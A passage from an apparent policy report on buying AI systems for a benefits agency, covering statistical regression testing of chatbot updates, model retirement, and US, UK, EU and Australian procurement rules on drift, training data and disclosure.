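The 455 questions on which the versions did equally well or badly say nothing about which is better. McNemar's test uses only the other 45. If the versions were equally good, about half of those should be newly wrong and half newly right. With *b* newly wrong and *c* newly right, the statistic is

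(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*) = (30 − 15)² / (30 + 15) = 5.0

This gives a *p*-value of about 0.025, so two equally good versions would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in 40. An exact calculation gives 0.036. If the agency had treated the results as if they came from two separate sets of questions, *p* would have been about 0.11, and the agency might have dismissed the fall as chance.

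The fall is probably real, but its size is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.4 to 5.6 percentage points. Staff should read all 30 answers newly marked wrong, because whether the fall matters depends on which questions are affected and how. If 20 of the answers tell disabled tenants that they cannot claim, the agency should reject the version whatever its average score. If most are correct but in an unexpected format, a small change to the instructions may fix them.

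### How tests mislead

With 50 questions instead of 500, a similar fall might mean three newly wrong answers and one newly right. Two equally good versions would produce a split at least that uneven more than 60% of the time, so the agency would learn almost nothing. A small set could also miss rare faults. If an update breaks the answers to 1% of questions, a random set of 50 has a 61% chance of containing none of those questions, compared with less than 1% for a set of 500.

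Language models can also give different answers to the same question, because the software usually picks each word partly at random. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 an opinion survey, 27% of its answers changed between the March and June versions. But two runs of the same version also differed, on 2.8% of answers for March and 7.0% for June. At the 2.8% rate, 14 of the agency's 500 answers would differ between two runs of an unchanged model.

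The agency should therefore run the current version twice before blaming an update. It can also ask each question five times and use the most common answer. If it asks 100 questions five times each, counting the answers as 500 separate cases in McNemar's test would overstate the evidence, because the five answers to each question are not independent. Setting randomness to zero helps, but batching and differences between machines can still change an answer.

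Test cases can also leak into a model's training data. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) list this contamination among the hard problems in evaluating language models. Testing a hosted model exposes the buyer's questions to the supplier, because they pass through the supplier's servers. If the supplier trains the next version on them and it gets 20 more right as a result, it scores 465 instead of 445, and a worse model appears better than the old one.

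The contract can forbid training on the agency's tests, but the agency would struggle to prove a breach, so it should keep a second set of questions that it sends only before a final decision. It can also rewrite some of the old questions with new names and amounts. If the chatbot does much worse on the rewritten ones, it was probably trained on the originals.

### When the supplier retires the old version first

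A fixed version lasts only as long as the supplier keeps it running. AI as Normal Technology criticised OpenAI in 2023 for keeping old versions for only a few months. When a supplier retires a version, requests for it may fail, which the agency would notice at once, or they may go to another model. In January 2026 the hosting company Together AI redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different one with 14 billion. Chauvin and colleagues detected the switch and found it in the company's public changelog. Customers who did not read the changelog could have kept using the old name without realising that another model was answering.

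Suppose the chatbot's supplier does the same halfway through the agency's tests. Provision 5.2.3-3 requires the agency to re-run its evaluations on a model it intends to use, so an agency that claims to follow the standard should not let the untested version answer claimants. It could suspend the chatbot and take questions by phone, which may mean long queues, have staff approve each answer, or limit the chatbot to subjects on which the new version has already passed. If the old model's weights are public, the agency could run that version itself, which would also let it check the model's hash.

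The agency also can no longer put questions to the old version, so without saved answers it cannot tell which errors are new. When it approves a version, it should save the answers to all 500 questions, along with the instructions and settings it used.

NCSC-NZ and its partners suggest that contracts include continuity requirements. For the chatbot, the most useful one would be a guaranteed period when the old and new versions run side by side. If the agency needs two weeks to run and mark the tests, two to adjust its instructions, and two to test again and inform users, that period should be at least six weeks. The supplier may reasonably want an exception for serious security flaws, since six more weeks on a version that attackers can exploit could be worse than an early switch.

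Retirement is less urgent for the fraud model because the agency keeps the file and can go on using it, but security updates may stop. ETSI requires developers to have contingency plans for when they cannot provide updates, and the agency should ask to see the plan before it buys.

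## Putting the requirements into United States federal contracts

US federal agencies can take some of the contract terms they need from government-wide rules. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets policy on how agencies spend money and manage technology, has issued three memoranda on AI. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the whole government, has written a contract clause for language models. OMB and GSA had aims besides security, such as competition between suppliers and political neutrality, so their rules cover drift, training data and disclosure unevenly.

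Suppose the benefits agency is a US federal body that is buying both the fraud model and the chatbot. Memoranda M-25-21, on using AI, and M-25-22, on buying it, apply to both systems. M-26-04 and the GSA clause are about language models, so the most detailed rules on disclosure would cover the chatbot but not the fraud model. The memoranda bind agencies, not suppliers, so a supplier has to do only what the agency writes into the contract.

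### Planning, testing and award

OMB's M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), covers AI purchases from planning to the end of the contract. It applies to contracts that agencies advertise from the end of September 2025 onwards. It exempts intelligence agencies, national security systems and common commercial products that include some AI, such as a word processor that corrects spelling.

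During planning, the agency brings together officials from fields such as purchasing, security, privacy and law to list the risks. It also makes a first judgement on whether the system is likely to be "high-impact", because the monitoring duties in M-25-21 depend on this. AI is high-impact if its output is the primary basis for decisions that significantly affect things such as people's civil rights, safety or access to housing.

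A fraud model that stops housing payments automatically would meet the definition. Even if a model only picks claims for investigation, a claimant can lose a month's rent because of its score if payments stop during the investigation. The agency could argue that such a model falls outside the definition because an investigator makes the decision, but it should also consider what happens to a claim after it gets a high score. The chatbot probably falls outside the definition as long as nobody decides claims based on its answers.

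When the agency invites bids, it must say, if practicable, whether it expects a high-impact use. It must also tell bidders what documentation they will have to supply for such a use. This is the best time to ask for dataset records and drift reports, because the agency can still choose another supplier. OMB suggests favouring bidders that document how they developed their foundation models or offer datasets under open licences. It wants to keep agencies from depending on one supplier, but an agency could use the same criteria to reward bidders that document their training data well.

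Before choosing among the proposed systems, the agency must test them "to the greatest extent practicable". The contract must let the agency evaluate the system regularly after the award, for example every three or six months. For its independent evaluations, the agency must use data it has defined itself. OMB says this data should be inaccessible to the supplier and as similar as possible to the data the system handles in use.

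The last condition means the agency has to keep its test data up to date, for example by adding app claims once the phone app launches. The agency may let the supplier run the tests instead, but it must then watch the testing closely and demand results detailed enough for somebody else to verify or reproduce, if practicable.

### Whose data the training rule protects

M-25-22 requires contracts to permanently prohibit suppliers from using non-public agency data or a system's results to further train publicly or commercially available AI, unless the agency explicitly consents.

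The fraud model's supplier could therefore retrain the agency's own copy on new verdicts, as long as it doesn't sell that copy to anyone else. It would need consent before adding the same claims to a model for other customers. The ban should also cover the chatbot's 500 test questions, which are non-public data that the agency enters into the system.

This rule protects the agency's data from the supplier, but M-25-22 doesn't require suppliers to record where they got their own training data, hash it or check it for poisoning. An agency could follow the memorandum in full and still buy version 2.0 of the fraud model, trained on the university's altered claims.

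### Operation, renewal and closeout

Before a system goes into service, a senior official must authorise it under the ordinary federal information security rules. M-25-21 also requires agencies to apply minimum risk practices to high-impact uses, including testing before deployment, an impact assessment, and ongoing monitoring for performance and adverse effects. It is the closest thing to a federal drift requirement for the fraud model, but it sets no drift statistic or threshold, so the agency must still make every choice the security guidance leaves open. Agencies can get waivers for high-impact uses where justified, according to National Law Review.

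M-25-22 requires contracts to ensure compliance with those practices, but OMB only encourages agencies to set requirements for the supplier's part in monitoring. An agency may require the supplier to monitor performance, correct unacceptable behaviour, meet a standard before releasing a new version and go back to the old version if the new one fails. The benefits agency needs roughly these terms, but the rules allow it to omit all of them. The provision on advance notice of new features is weaker still, since agencies "should consider" it where relevant.

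OMB also advises agencies to decide in advance what would make them stop using a system, and mentions changes in model performance as a possible signal. The benefits agency could write down that it will suspend the fraud model if random samples show it catching less than 45% of fraud for two quarters in a row. Staff who detect drift would then not have to argue about how much is too much.

Agencies can improve older contracts when they renew them. M-25-22 applies whenever an agency exercises an option to extend a contract, even one signed before the memorandum existed. When a contract ends, the agency and the supplier should agree on what data the agency will get, in what format and for how long. For the fraud model, that data should include the drift monitor's reference data and the saved scores, because the agency would need both to compare a new supplier's model with the old one.

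These rules can change with a new administration. M-25-22 replaced a memorandum that the Biden administration had issued the year before. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* notes that when President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, agencies' actions under the order stayed in place until someone reviewed them. A term in a signed contract lasts for the length of the contract, which is a good reason to write out the duties rather than just cite a memorandum by number.

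### What agencies must ask about language models

M-26-04, or OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), carries out an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". The order sets two principles for language models that agencies buy. They must be truthful when users ask for facts, and they must be politically neutral. Agencies have to obtain enough information from suppliers to judge whether a model complies, and must request at least four things:

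| Minimum request | What OMB expects in it | Possible use for security |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable use policy | The uses the developer considers appropriate and inappropriate | Shows whether the developer had the agency's use in mind |
| Model, system or data cards | Often a summary of training, known risks and test scores | May name the sources of the training data |
| Resources for users | Tutorials, developer guides and similar help | May explain limitations and safe settings |
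| A way to send feedback | A contact for reporting outputs that violate the principles | Staff could also report wrong answers caused by drift |

Most of the useful facts would be in the cards, but OMB notes that suppliers seldom produce all three types. A supplier that sends a model card and no data card has probably met the minimum. The list doesn't include a hash, a list of datasets or an SBOM, so a buyer would get much less information from it than from the G7 list.

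If the planned use calls for more assurance, an agency may ask for further information of four kinds:

- **Training.** What the developer did to make answers factual, the standing instructions it gives the model, the outputs it filters, its testing for bias, any training outside the United States, and any changes made to comply with another government's rules.
- **Evaluations.** The supplier's results and methods in tests for bias, and its scores for honesty, helpfulness and accuracy.
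- **Controls.** Tools for adding instructions or comparing models, and features that show where an answer came from.
- **Changes by others.** Any filters, instructions or fine-tuning that a reseller has added to the developer's model.

OMB advises agencies to avoid, where practicable, requirements that make a supplier disclose sensitive technical data such as model weights. An agency could still ask for a hash of the weights, since nobody can work out the weights from a hash. The agency could not check the chatbot's hash itself, but it could store the hash and ask an independent assessor to compare it with the model on the supplier's servers.

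Any security benefit is incidental. A poisoned chatbot could be politically neutral and still give false answers about housing benefit whenever a trigger phrase appears. The questions about foreign training and changes by resellers come closest to supply chain security, because the answers show who has had a chance to alter the model. Even these questions are optional, and OMB wants requests for further information to focus on matters directly relevant to the two principles. An agency that wants to know about poisoning should base its request on its security duties instead.

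M-26-04 covers language models that agencies have sought since 11 December 2025. Agencies should add its terms to older contracts where practicable, and at the latest before extending them. National security systems are exempt. Models that agencies obtain under a free, open-source licence are also exempt, but OMB tells agencies to establish checks for them. Agencies only have to consider whether to apply the requirements to other kinds of model. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless OMB decides otherwise.

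### Suppliers that test themselves

An obvious criticism of M-26-04 is that suppliers evaluate themselves. The cards come from the developer, and the bias results an agency may request come from tests "conducted by the vendor". A supplier can choose the questions, run several tests and publish only its best result. OMB does not require an outside tester. It also admits that a reseller can offer only what information the developer is willing to share.

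M-26-04 is meant to work alongside other safeguards. M-25-22 tells agencies to test systems themselves, using data the supplier cannot see. Agencies must also give their staff a way to report outputs that break the principles. They should make the terms material to payment so that they can end the contract if a supplier refuses to correct a fault.

An agency's own tests work fairly well for behaviour it can observe. Staff can ask the chatbot matched questions about two political parties, or run the 500-question regression test, without trusting the supplier's scores. Such tests will not reliably reveal training data or dormant backdoors, so the agency still has only the supplier's word as evidence on those points.

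### GSA's clause, from draft to contract

GSA published the first draft of its contract clause 552.239-7001, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), in March. It published a revision on 17 June in *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026) and took comments until 3 August. GSA issued the final text on 28 September, and the clause took effect on 19 October.

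| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Scope** | Contracts for AI capabilities of any kind | GSA contracts under which a language model will process government data | GSA purchases in which a language model is a material feature and government data goes directly into it or comes out of it |
| **Disclosure** | All AI systems used, within 30 days of award | All language models "used or made available", within 120 days of starting work if the contract gives no date | Includes changes made for foreign governments, and a summary of the steps the system records |
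| **Data use** | No training or improving of AI with government data | Same ban | Same ban, unless the contract expressly allows it |
| **Change notice** | 30 days before planned changes to disclosed systems or providers; 7 days after finding that a change did harm | 30 days before planned material changes, including a new model; 7 days after finding that a change did harm | Includes notice within 7 days of a material change that makes the model worse |
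| **Supplier liability** | Answers for every AI provider it uses; no cap on the cost of removing a system that breaks the neutrality rules | Must choose and oversee providers with due diligence; the contracting officer sets a cap on removal costs | Must use best efforts to vet subcontractors; removal costs capped at 25% of the affected order |

The change in scope matters most for the fraud model. The March draft applied to any AI, so it would have covered this model. The June draft covered only language models, and the fraud model has been outside the clause ever since. The benefits agency would therefore get GSA's terms for a chatbot but not for the fraud model, whose output can determine who gets investigated.

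GSA narrowed the clause because contractors had objected to its breadth. In *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) explain that under the March draft, a consultant who used an AI tool for almost any part of a contract might have had to comply. They add that the June draft was broader in one respect, because it applied to every kind of GSA contract, while the March draft was tied to the Multiple Award Schedule, GSA's catalogue of long-term contracts with pre-agreed prices.

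The June draft gave suppliers more time to disclose information and let them withhold more of it. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) notes a new exemption for source code, model weights and trade secrets. Both drafts let the government request existing documents on a model's limitations, known biases and performance, and any other information it needed to monitor risks. Neither specifically required a list of training datasets, and a supplier could easily have called such a list a trade secret.

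The March draft would have helped the government test updates by requiring contractors to make a "reasonable effort" to let it use the old and new models side by side for 30 days before a major change, or 15 days before a minor one. Those periods are shorter than the six weeks the benefits agency would need for its chatbot, but they would have been a useful start. On neutrality, the March draft required only "commercial efforts" to follow the principles, whereas the June draft required contractors to "ensure" that their models followed them.

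### What suppliers objected to

The longest objections concern models that a contractor sells but does not control. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), written for companies that sell to the government, say that most contractors use or build on somebody else's model. The June draft let contractors show diligence by passing the clause's terms to the developer or by getting a signed attestation that the developer had met those terms. The Coalition replied that large developers offer every customer the same fixed terms and do not sign statements for individual customers.

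The Coalition made the same argument about change notices, saying that a contractor cannot give 30 days' warning of an update it learns about from the developer's release notes. It wanted notice to be required only for changes that the contractor knew about or could reasonably have discovered. It also said that contractors have no access to information about where a model's training data came from, so they should not be in breach for failing to supply it.

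These are real difficulties, and the chatbot's supplier would have them too if it had built on another firm's model. But if the supplier is excused whenever the developer refuses to answer, nobody has a duty to tell the agency anything. The Coalition's most promising suggestion was that GSA negotiate terms with the main model developers itself and publish a list of those it had accepted. A developer can ignore a small reseller much more easily than it can ignore the government's central buyer.

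Other comments dealt with open models. Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies worried that the clause might exclude open-source AI. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, welcomed the narrower licence and the softer rules on foreign components. However, it said the duty to pass on terms was unworkable for developers who publish their weights, since they may not know who is using the model. It also asked for a phased introduction.

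GSA accepted several of these points. According to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, contractors now have to pass terms on only to subcontractors that handle government data, as Nvidia had asked. Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) explains that contractors can use attestations and existing security or audit documents to show that they have vetted those subcontractors. This is close to what the Coalition had requested. The clause still makes contractors responsible even when they do not control the underlying model.

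GSA's clause also no longer includes the strict neutrality terms. Contractors must now use "reasonable efforts" to make a model factual and objective. M-26-04 still requires contracts for language models to address compliance with both of its principles, so an agency that relies on GSA's clause alone may have to add a term on neutrality.

Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) reports that GSA's clause still overrides a contractor's own commercial agreements. GSA's ban on suppliers training on users' questions therefore applies even if the chatbot's standard terms allow it. Will's *‘Hallelujah’* (2026) found that some commenters on the drafts were relieved by the final version but still worried about how it would work in practice.

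### The clause in December 2026

The clause is in force, but GSA has not yet made it a permanent regulation. It is a "class deviation", an approved departure from the agency's normal purchasing rules, and it remains policy until GSA withdraws it or adopts it through formal rulemaking. The rulemaking will include another round of public comment, but GSA had not announced dates for it by early October.

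GSA has required the clause in new solicitations since 19 October, and contracting officers, who sign and manage contracts, may add it to older ones, according to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. Schedule contracts get it through a general update that GSA planned for 6 November, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

The clause does not cover a language model that a contractor uses only for its own internal work, without giving the government access to the model. If a consultant uses a chatbot to draft a report on benefit fraud, the agency normally gets none of the clause's protections, though other rules on handling government data may still apply.

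### What the clause does about drift and poisoning

Contractors have to tell the government within seven days about a material change that degrades a model's performance or truthfulness. The duty appears to cover changes to the model or service, not changes in the world. If benefit rules change in April and a chatbot keeps giving the March answers, the supplier has changed nothing and probably owes no notice. In both drafts, the seven days began when the contractor *identified* the harmful change, so a supplier that never tested its updates had nothing to report.

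The government can look for drift itself, because it keeps the right to run automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety and "other factors" of its choice. It may also suspend a model at any time. The March draft treated the government's test questions as government data, which a contractor may not train on. An agency can therefore monitor the chatbot quite well, but only if it has the staff to write and mark the tests.

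The June draft made monitoring harder for the supplier by calling for logs that track processing without capturing government data, and for controls that keep the supplier's staff from seeing that data in normal operation. Without a record of what claimants ask, a supplier cannot compare this month's questions with last year's. It could instead count categories of question, as Microsoft does for its office software, or leave drift monitoring to the agency, and the contract should specify which.

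Limits on data use give some protection against poisoning. The June draft barred suppliers from improving a system with feedback that contained government data, which would have blocked one route for an attack in which users rate the chatbot's wrong answers as helpful. The Coalition complained that the rule could also stop a supplier from fixing a defect found through automated error reports. Both points are right, and a contract could reconcile them by letting the supplier use such reports to find faults but not as training examples.

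The final clause also contains a small incentive to publish training data. It exempts "fully open" models from its terms on foreign ownership and control. To qualify, a developer must publish the model's architecture, weights, code, and training and test datasets, so releasing only the weights is not enough. Outsiders can then search the datasets for poisoned records, though publication does not guarantee that the data is clean.

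### When a supplier has to report an incident

A contractor must report a security incident to the contracting officer within 72 hours of discovery if the incident affects a language model and may affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of government data. The contractor must then send daily updates until it resolves the incident. The June draft covered any incident at any company that handled government data, even if the incident had nothing to do with the model.

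The drafts took their definition of an incident from a federal law on information security that predates language models. The Coalition objected that GSA had not defined an AI-specific incident. Some cases are therefore unclear. For example, a developer might find poisoned documents in the chatbot's training data but no sign that anybody has used a trigger. The chatbot's answers count as government data, so a backdoor that could falsify them arguably threatens the integrity of that data, but a supplier could equally argue that no incident has occurred yet. The benefits agency should settle this in advance by listing confirmed poisoning of training data as a reportable event.

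Ordinary drift is even less likely to count, because it involves no attack. A chatbot that gradually gives more wrong answers may harm as many claimants as a hacked one, but the 72-hour rule would probably not apply. Incidents involving language models are hard to reproduce, as participants heard at NIST's workshop in May 2026, so the agency should save the questions and answers in case the supplier disputes its complaint.

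Records can also be deleted too early. Both drafts required contractors to keep logs for at least 90 days after a security incident involving government data. In the fraud model example, the intruder gained control of the university's download page on 20 April. Ninety days from the break-in would have ended on 19 July, before the university announced it in August. The clause also requires contractors to delete government data when a contract ends, unless the contracting officer directs otherwise. Before the officer decides, the agency should get copies of any records it would need to trace a poisoned source later.

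### Software attestations and defence purchases

Until January 2026, agencies had to collect signed statements from the producers of most software they used, confirming that the producers followed certain secure development practices. OMB's memorandum M-26-05 ended that requirement. Each agency now decides what assurance it needs based on its own view of the risks. It may still use the old form for these statements, and it may require suppliers by contract to provide an SBOM on request.

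The loss for AI is modest because the form covered how producers wrote and built their code, not training data. But the federal government no longer has a general rule requiring software suppliers to attest to anything about security, so it has no existing requirement to which it could add the data security sheet's proposed statement on "known compromised data".

Congress has gone further for the military. Section 1513 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Defense Department to develop a security framework for the AI it acquires and to build that framework into its procurement rules. The framework must address tampering, theft and supply chain risks, including data poisoning. Section 1512 requires a department-wide policy on AI security that covers monitoring. Suppliers must meet the section 1513 requirements only when those requirements are written into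 their contracts. If they are, a company that sells AI to both the military and civilian agencies may find it easier to keep the same training data records for both.

### Which rule covers what

The table applies to a civilian agency that buys the fraud model for a high-impact use and buys the chatbot through GSA. An empty cell means that neither the memoranda nor GSA's clause specifically requires or recommends the task.

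| Task | Fraud model | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| **Drift** | | |
| Agency monitors performance | M-25-21 and M-25-22 | M-25-22; GSA clause gives a right to test |
| Supplier monitors performance | M-25-22 (encouraged) | M-25-22 (encouraged) |
| Use of a set drift statistic or threshold | | |
| Return to an earlier version after a failed update | M-25-22 (encouraged) | M-25-22 (encouraged) |
| **Data** | | |
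| No training of commercial models on agency data | M-25-22 | M-25-22 and GSA clause |
| Record of where the supplier's training data came from | | M-26-04, if a card happens to include it |
| Hashes and signatures for training data | | |
| Checks for poisoned training data | | |
| **Disclosure** | | |
| Documents about the model | M-25-22, for the impact assessment | M-26-04 |
| SBOM | M-26-05 (optional) | M-26-05 (optional) |
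| Notice of new features | M-25-22 (to consider) | M-25-22 (to consider) |
| Notice that a change has made the model worse | | GSA clause, within 7 days |
| Attestation that training data contains nothing known to be compromised | | |

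## Buying AI in the United Kingdom, the European Union and Australia

A British benefits agency has to write nearly all its own contract terms on drift, training data and disclosure. In the European Union, the AI Act will impose duties on the fraud model's supplier, but not before December 2027. Australia relies on voluntary guidance and contract templates, which include the strictest terms on model changes.

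### The United Kingdom's procurement note

The British government's procurement policy note on AI, *PPN 017* (2025), deals mainly with suppliers who use AI to write their bids. It applies to central government departments, their executive agencies and other national public bodies. Local councils are outside its scope but may choose to apply it. Procurement Pathway's *PPN 017 Improving Transparency of AI use in Procurement* adds that the note does not cover "special regime" contracts, which follow separate procurement rules.

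The note has little force, even for the bodies it covers. It is an information note with three sample questions that buyers can add to a tender. Two cover whether the supplier used AI to prepare the bid. The third covers whether the product or service uses AI, and how. Buyers should not score the answers, so a supplier that replies "we use machine learning to score claims" loses no marks.

The third question is most useful when the AI is part of a larger product. The note's example is a video conferencing system that also transcribes meetings. If the benefits agency bought such a system for interviews with claimants, the supplier might want to train its models on the transcripts. The note suggests contract terms that forbid this unless the buyer agrees in writing. It also recommends controls to stop suppliers training AI on confidential tender documents. In a tender for a fraud detector,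 those documents might describe the current system's weaknesses.

*PPN 017* does not cover model drift or the origin of a supplier's own training data, and it mentions neither the UK Code nor the European standard. It refers buyers to the *Guidelines for AI Procurement*, which date from 2020, before the Code or the standard existed. No general British procurement rule appears to make the Code or the standard a contract condition.

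The agency can still do so itself. The note allows buyers to ask and score their own questions about AI if the questions fit the contract's requirements, comply with procurement law and come with an explanation of the scoring. The agency could award marks for a dataset manifest, a year of drift reports or the results of a test with planted records. It should then write the winning supplier's answers into the contract, along with any recommendations it relies on from the European standard, changing "should" to "shall".

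### The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems

The AI Act classes a system as high-risk if public authorities use it to judge who is eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. A fraud model whose scores can stop housing payments would probably be high-risk. The Act exempts some systems that do not materially influence decisions, but never those that profile people. A model that scores individual claimants very likely does profile them. A chatbot that only explains the benefit rules is probably not high-risk.

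Article 10 requires the supplier to manage its training, validation and test data appropriately, which includes dealing with the data's origin, preparation, possible biases and gaps. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. This goes further on quality than the European standard, but it does not specifically require hashes or signatures, so a supplier could describe the university's claims dataset accurately and still be unable to show which copy it used.

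Under Article 11, the supplier must write technical documentation before the sale and keep it up to date. Annex IV requires it to cover where the training data came from, how the supplier obtained, labelled and cleaned the data, and the plan for monitoring the system after sale. The documentation is for the authorities that enforce the Act. The buyer is entitled to instructions for use, which contain less about the data.

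Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cyber security throughout a system's life. Its listed measures include protection against data poisoning, where appropriate. It also requires suppliers of systems that keep learning after sale to reduce the risk of biased outputs influencing later inputs. The fraud model could have a similar problem if its supplier labels every uninvestigated claim as honest and retrains on those labels.

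Neither these three articles nor Article 72 mentions drift, but Article 72 comes closest to requiring suppliers to look for it. The supplier must actively collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, and use it to check whether the system still complies with the Act. The Act does not set a statistic, threshold or interval. Operators must also monitor the system according to the supplier's instructions and report risks. The agency would therefore need instructions that explain what to measure, and the supplier would need the agency's verdicts to measure accuracy.

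### The new dates and the old systems

The duties for high-risk systems such as the fraud model were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them. According to Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, the amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, came out on 24 July and took effect on 27 July.

According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in listed fields, including access to essential services. This is therefore the date for the fraud model. For AI built into products already covered by EU safety legislation, the date is 2 August 2028.

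The high-risk duties apply to systems already on the market before the relevant date only if their design later changes significantly. For systems meant for public authorities, the Act as adopted in 2024 also set a final deadline of 2 August 2030. The amending law clarifies which systems qualify for this grace period, as Cuatrecasas notes. An agency that buys a fraud model in early 2027 might therefore use it for three years before the Act obliges the supplier to document its training data. Until then, the agency would have only the rights in its contract.

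### No presumption from the European standard

A supplier that follows EN 304 223 gets no legal presumption of compliance with the AI Act, even though ETSI has adopted the standard. The Act grants that presumption only to systems that conform to a harmonised standard whose reference the EU has published in its Official Journal, and only for the requirements the standard covers. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that harmonised standards for the Act are still being developed, which was one of the reasons for the delay.

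Conforming to EN 304 223 could still help a supplier show what it did. For example, an audit trail kept for the standard would contain some of the facts that Article 10 and Annex IV require, but it would not show that the data sufficiently represents rural claimants.

A public buyer in the EU may also name the standard in a tender, although procurement law generally requires the buyer to accept equivalent solutions. The tender should therefore explain what an equivalent must achieve, such as tracing each model version to its training files. Otherwise the buyer may have to argue over whether a supplier's internal security policy is good enough.

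### What the EU model clauses put into a contract

An agency can impose similar duties by contract before December 2027. The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) adapt many of the Act's requirements for public buyers. They are a working document, not the Commission's official position. Inside Privacy's *EU's Community of Practice publishes updated AI model contractual clauses* describes them as non-binding and dates the current version to 5 March 2025.

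| Duty in the Act | What the clauses put into the contract | What the agency still has to add |
|---|---|---|
| Data governance (Article 10) | Nearly the same duties, extended to any later use of data that may affect the system | Hashes, signatures and specific checks for poisoning |
| Technical documentation (Article 11 and Annex IV) | The supplier gives the documentation to the buyer on delivery | The plan for monitoring after sale, which is missing from the clauses' list of contents |
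| Accuracy and cyber security (Article 15) | Accuracy levels and security measures, set out in two annexes | The accuracy figures and the specific measures |
| Monitoring after sale (Article 72) | No separate clause, though the supplier's risk reviews must use monitoring data | What to measure, how often, and when to raise an alarm |

The documentation clause gives the buyer more than the Act does. The documents must be detailed enough for the agency, or somebody it hires, to judge whether the system meets the contract. The agency can also ask for the supplier's datasets, including those from third parties, and the supplier must hand them over unless the parties agree otherwise in an annex. Few suppliers would sign that without adding exceptions in the annex. An agency that accepts an exception for confidential data should at least keep the right to a list of the files and their hashes.

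The clauses on data assume that the supplier or its subcontractors have full access to the datasets. That would not be true for version 2.1 of the fraud model, which the supplier built on the public model Plover without knowing all of Plover's training data. If the supplier signed the clauses unchanged, it would be promising that data it had never seen was representative and as free of errors as possible. The supplier could not check that promise, so it would give the agency little protection. The agency should therefore ask for extra testing and a list of the unknown datasets.

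The accuracy clause can make drift a breach of contract. The supplier must ensure that the system meets the contract's requirements, including the accuracy levels in the annex, from delivery until the contract ends. Suppose the annex requires the model to catch at least 55% of fraud. If fraudsters change their methods and the figure falls to 45%, the agency can argue that the supplier is in breach even though nobody has changed the model. The supplier must then correct the fault immediately.

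The agency would have to investigate many claims to prove the fall. At a fraud rate of 2%, a random sample of 2,500 claims would contain about 50 frauds, too few to tell 45% from 55%. About 400 frauds would be enough, but the agency would have to investigate about 20,000 claims to find them. Adding a second measure to the annex, the share of flagged claims that turn out to be fraudulent, would cost less because staff investigate those claims anyway. The agency would still need the random sample to find frauds that the model misses.

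A supplier may reasonably refuse to guarantee accuracy against future types of fraud, or charge heavily for the risk. As a compromise, the contract could treat a fall in accuracy as a breach only if the supplier fails to restore it within, say, 60 days of receiving enough new verdicts to retrain the model.

For systems that are not high-risk, such as the chatbot, the European Commission's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses* page also offers a light version and a commentary. In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, Sanchez-Graells warns that buyers who start from the light version may leave out terms they need unless they also know the full version. The agency could avoid this by starting from the full version and recording why it removed each clause. Neither version is a complete contract, so the agency also needs other terms, such as those on price and termination.

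### Australia's technical standard

The Digital Transformation Agency's *Australian Government AI technical standard* (2025) has 148 criteria that cover an AI system from design to shutdown. It applies whether an agency builds a system or buys it. Some criteria are "required" and others "recommended", but this distinction matters only to agencies that adopt the standard. When the Digital Transformation Agency (2025) released it in July 2025, it encouraged agencies to apply the standard but did not require them to.

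Unlike the AI Act's articles, the standard mentions drift explicitly. Criterion 130 is to "monitor performance and AI drift as per pre-defined metrics". The standard requires agencies to choose metrics at an earlier step, so an agency that adopts it should know before launch what it will measure. It could use the population stability index to monitor the inputs and a random sample to measure accuracy.

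The criterion on data provenance, which calls for mapping the data supply chain and ensuring traceability, is only recommended. An agency could arguably meet the standard without being able to trace a poisoned file to the university's website. But the standard does require "end-to-end auditability" and version control for models, and an auditor might decide that neither is much use if nobody knows where the data came from. The agency can avoid this dispute by making traceability a contract term.

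Australian Government Architecture's *AI technical standard for Australian Government* includes a criterion on returning to the last stable version after a failure, and now has an addendum on AI agents. A fraud model that stopped payments and wrote to claimants by itself might need the addendum, but one that only scored claims would not.

### Australia's model clauses and contract template

Australia published model clauses for AI contracts on 17 March 2025. *New model clauses for AI and what they mean for procurement* (Dawson, Clarke and colleagues, 2025) points out that the clauses are not mandatory but show suppliers what the government expects. Later that year, the Digital Transformation Agency published its *AI Contract Template (Cloud version)*, which builds on the clauses, as techpartner.news reported in *DTA exploring AI use in tender evaluations*. The template covers AI that runs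 as a cloud service, so it would suit the chatbot, but it would suit the fraud model only if the supplier hosted that model.

The template obliges the supplier to comply with the AI technical standard (clause 30.4), so a voluntary standard becomes binding once both parties sign. British procurement guidance has no similar clause for the UK Code. The technical standard is written for government agencies, and some of its criteria are hard to apply to a company. The contract should list the criteria the supplier must meet and state whether the recommended ones are also mandatory.

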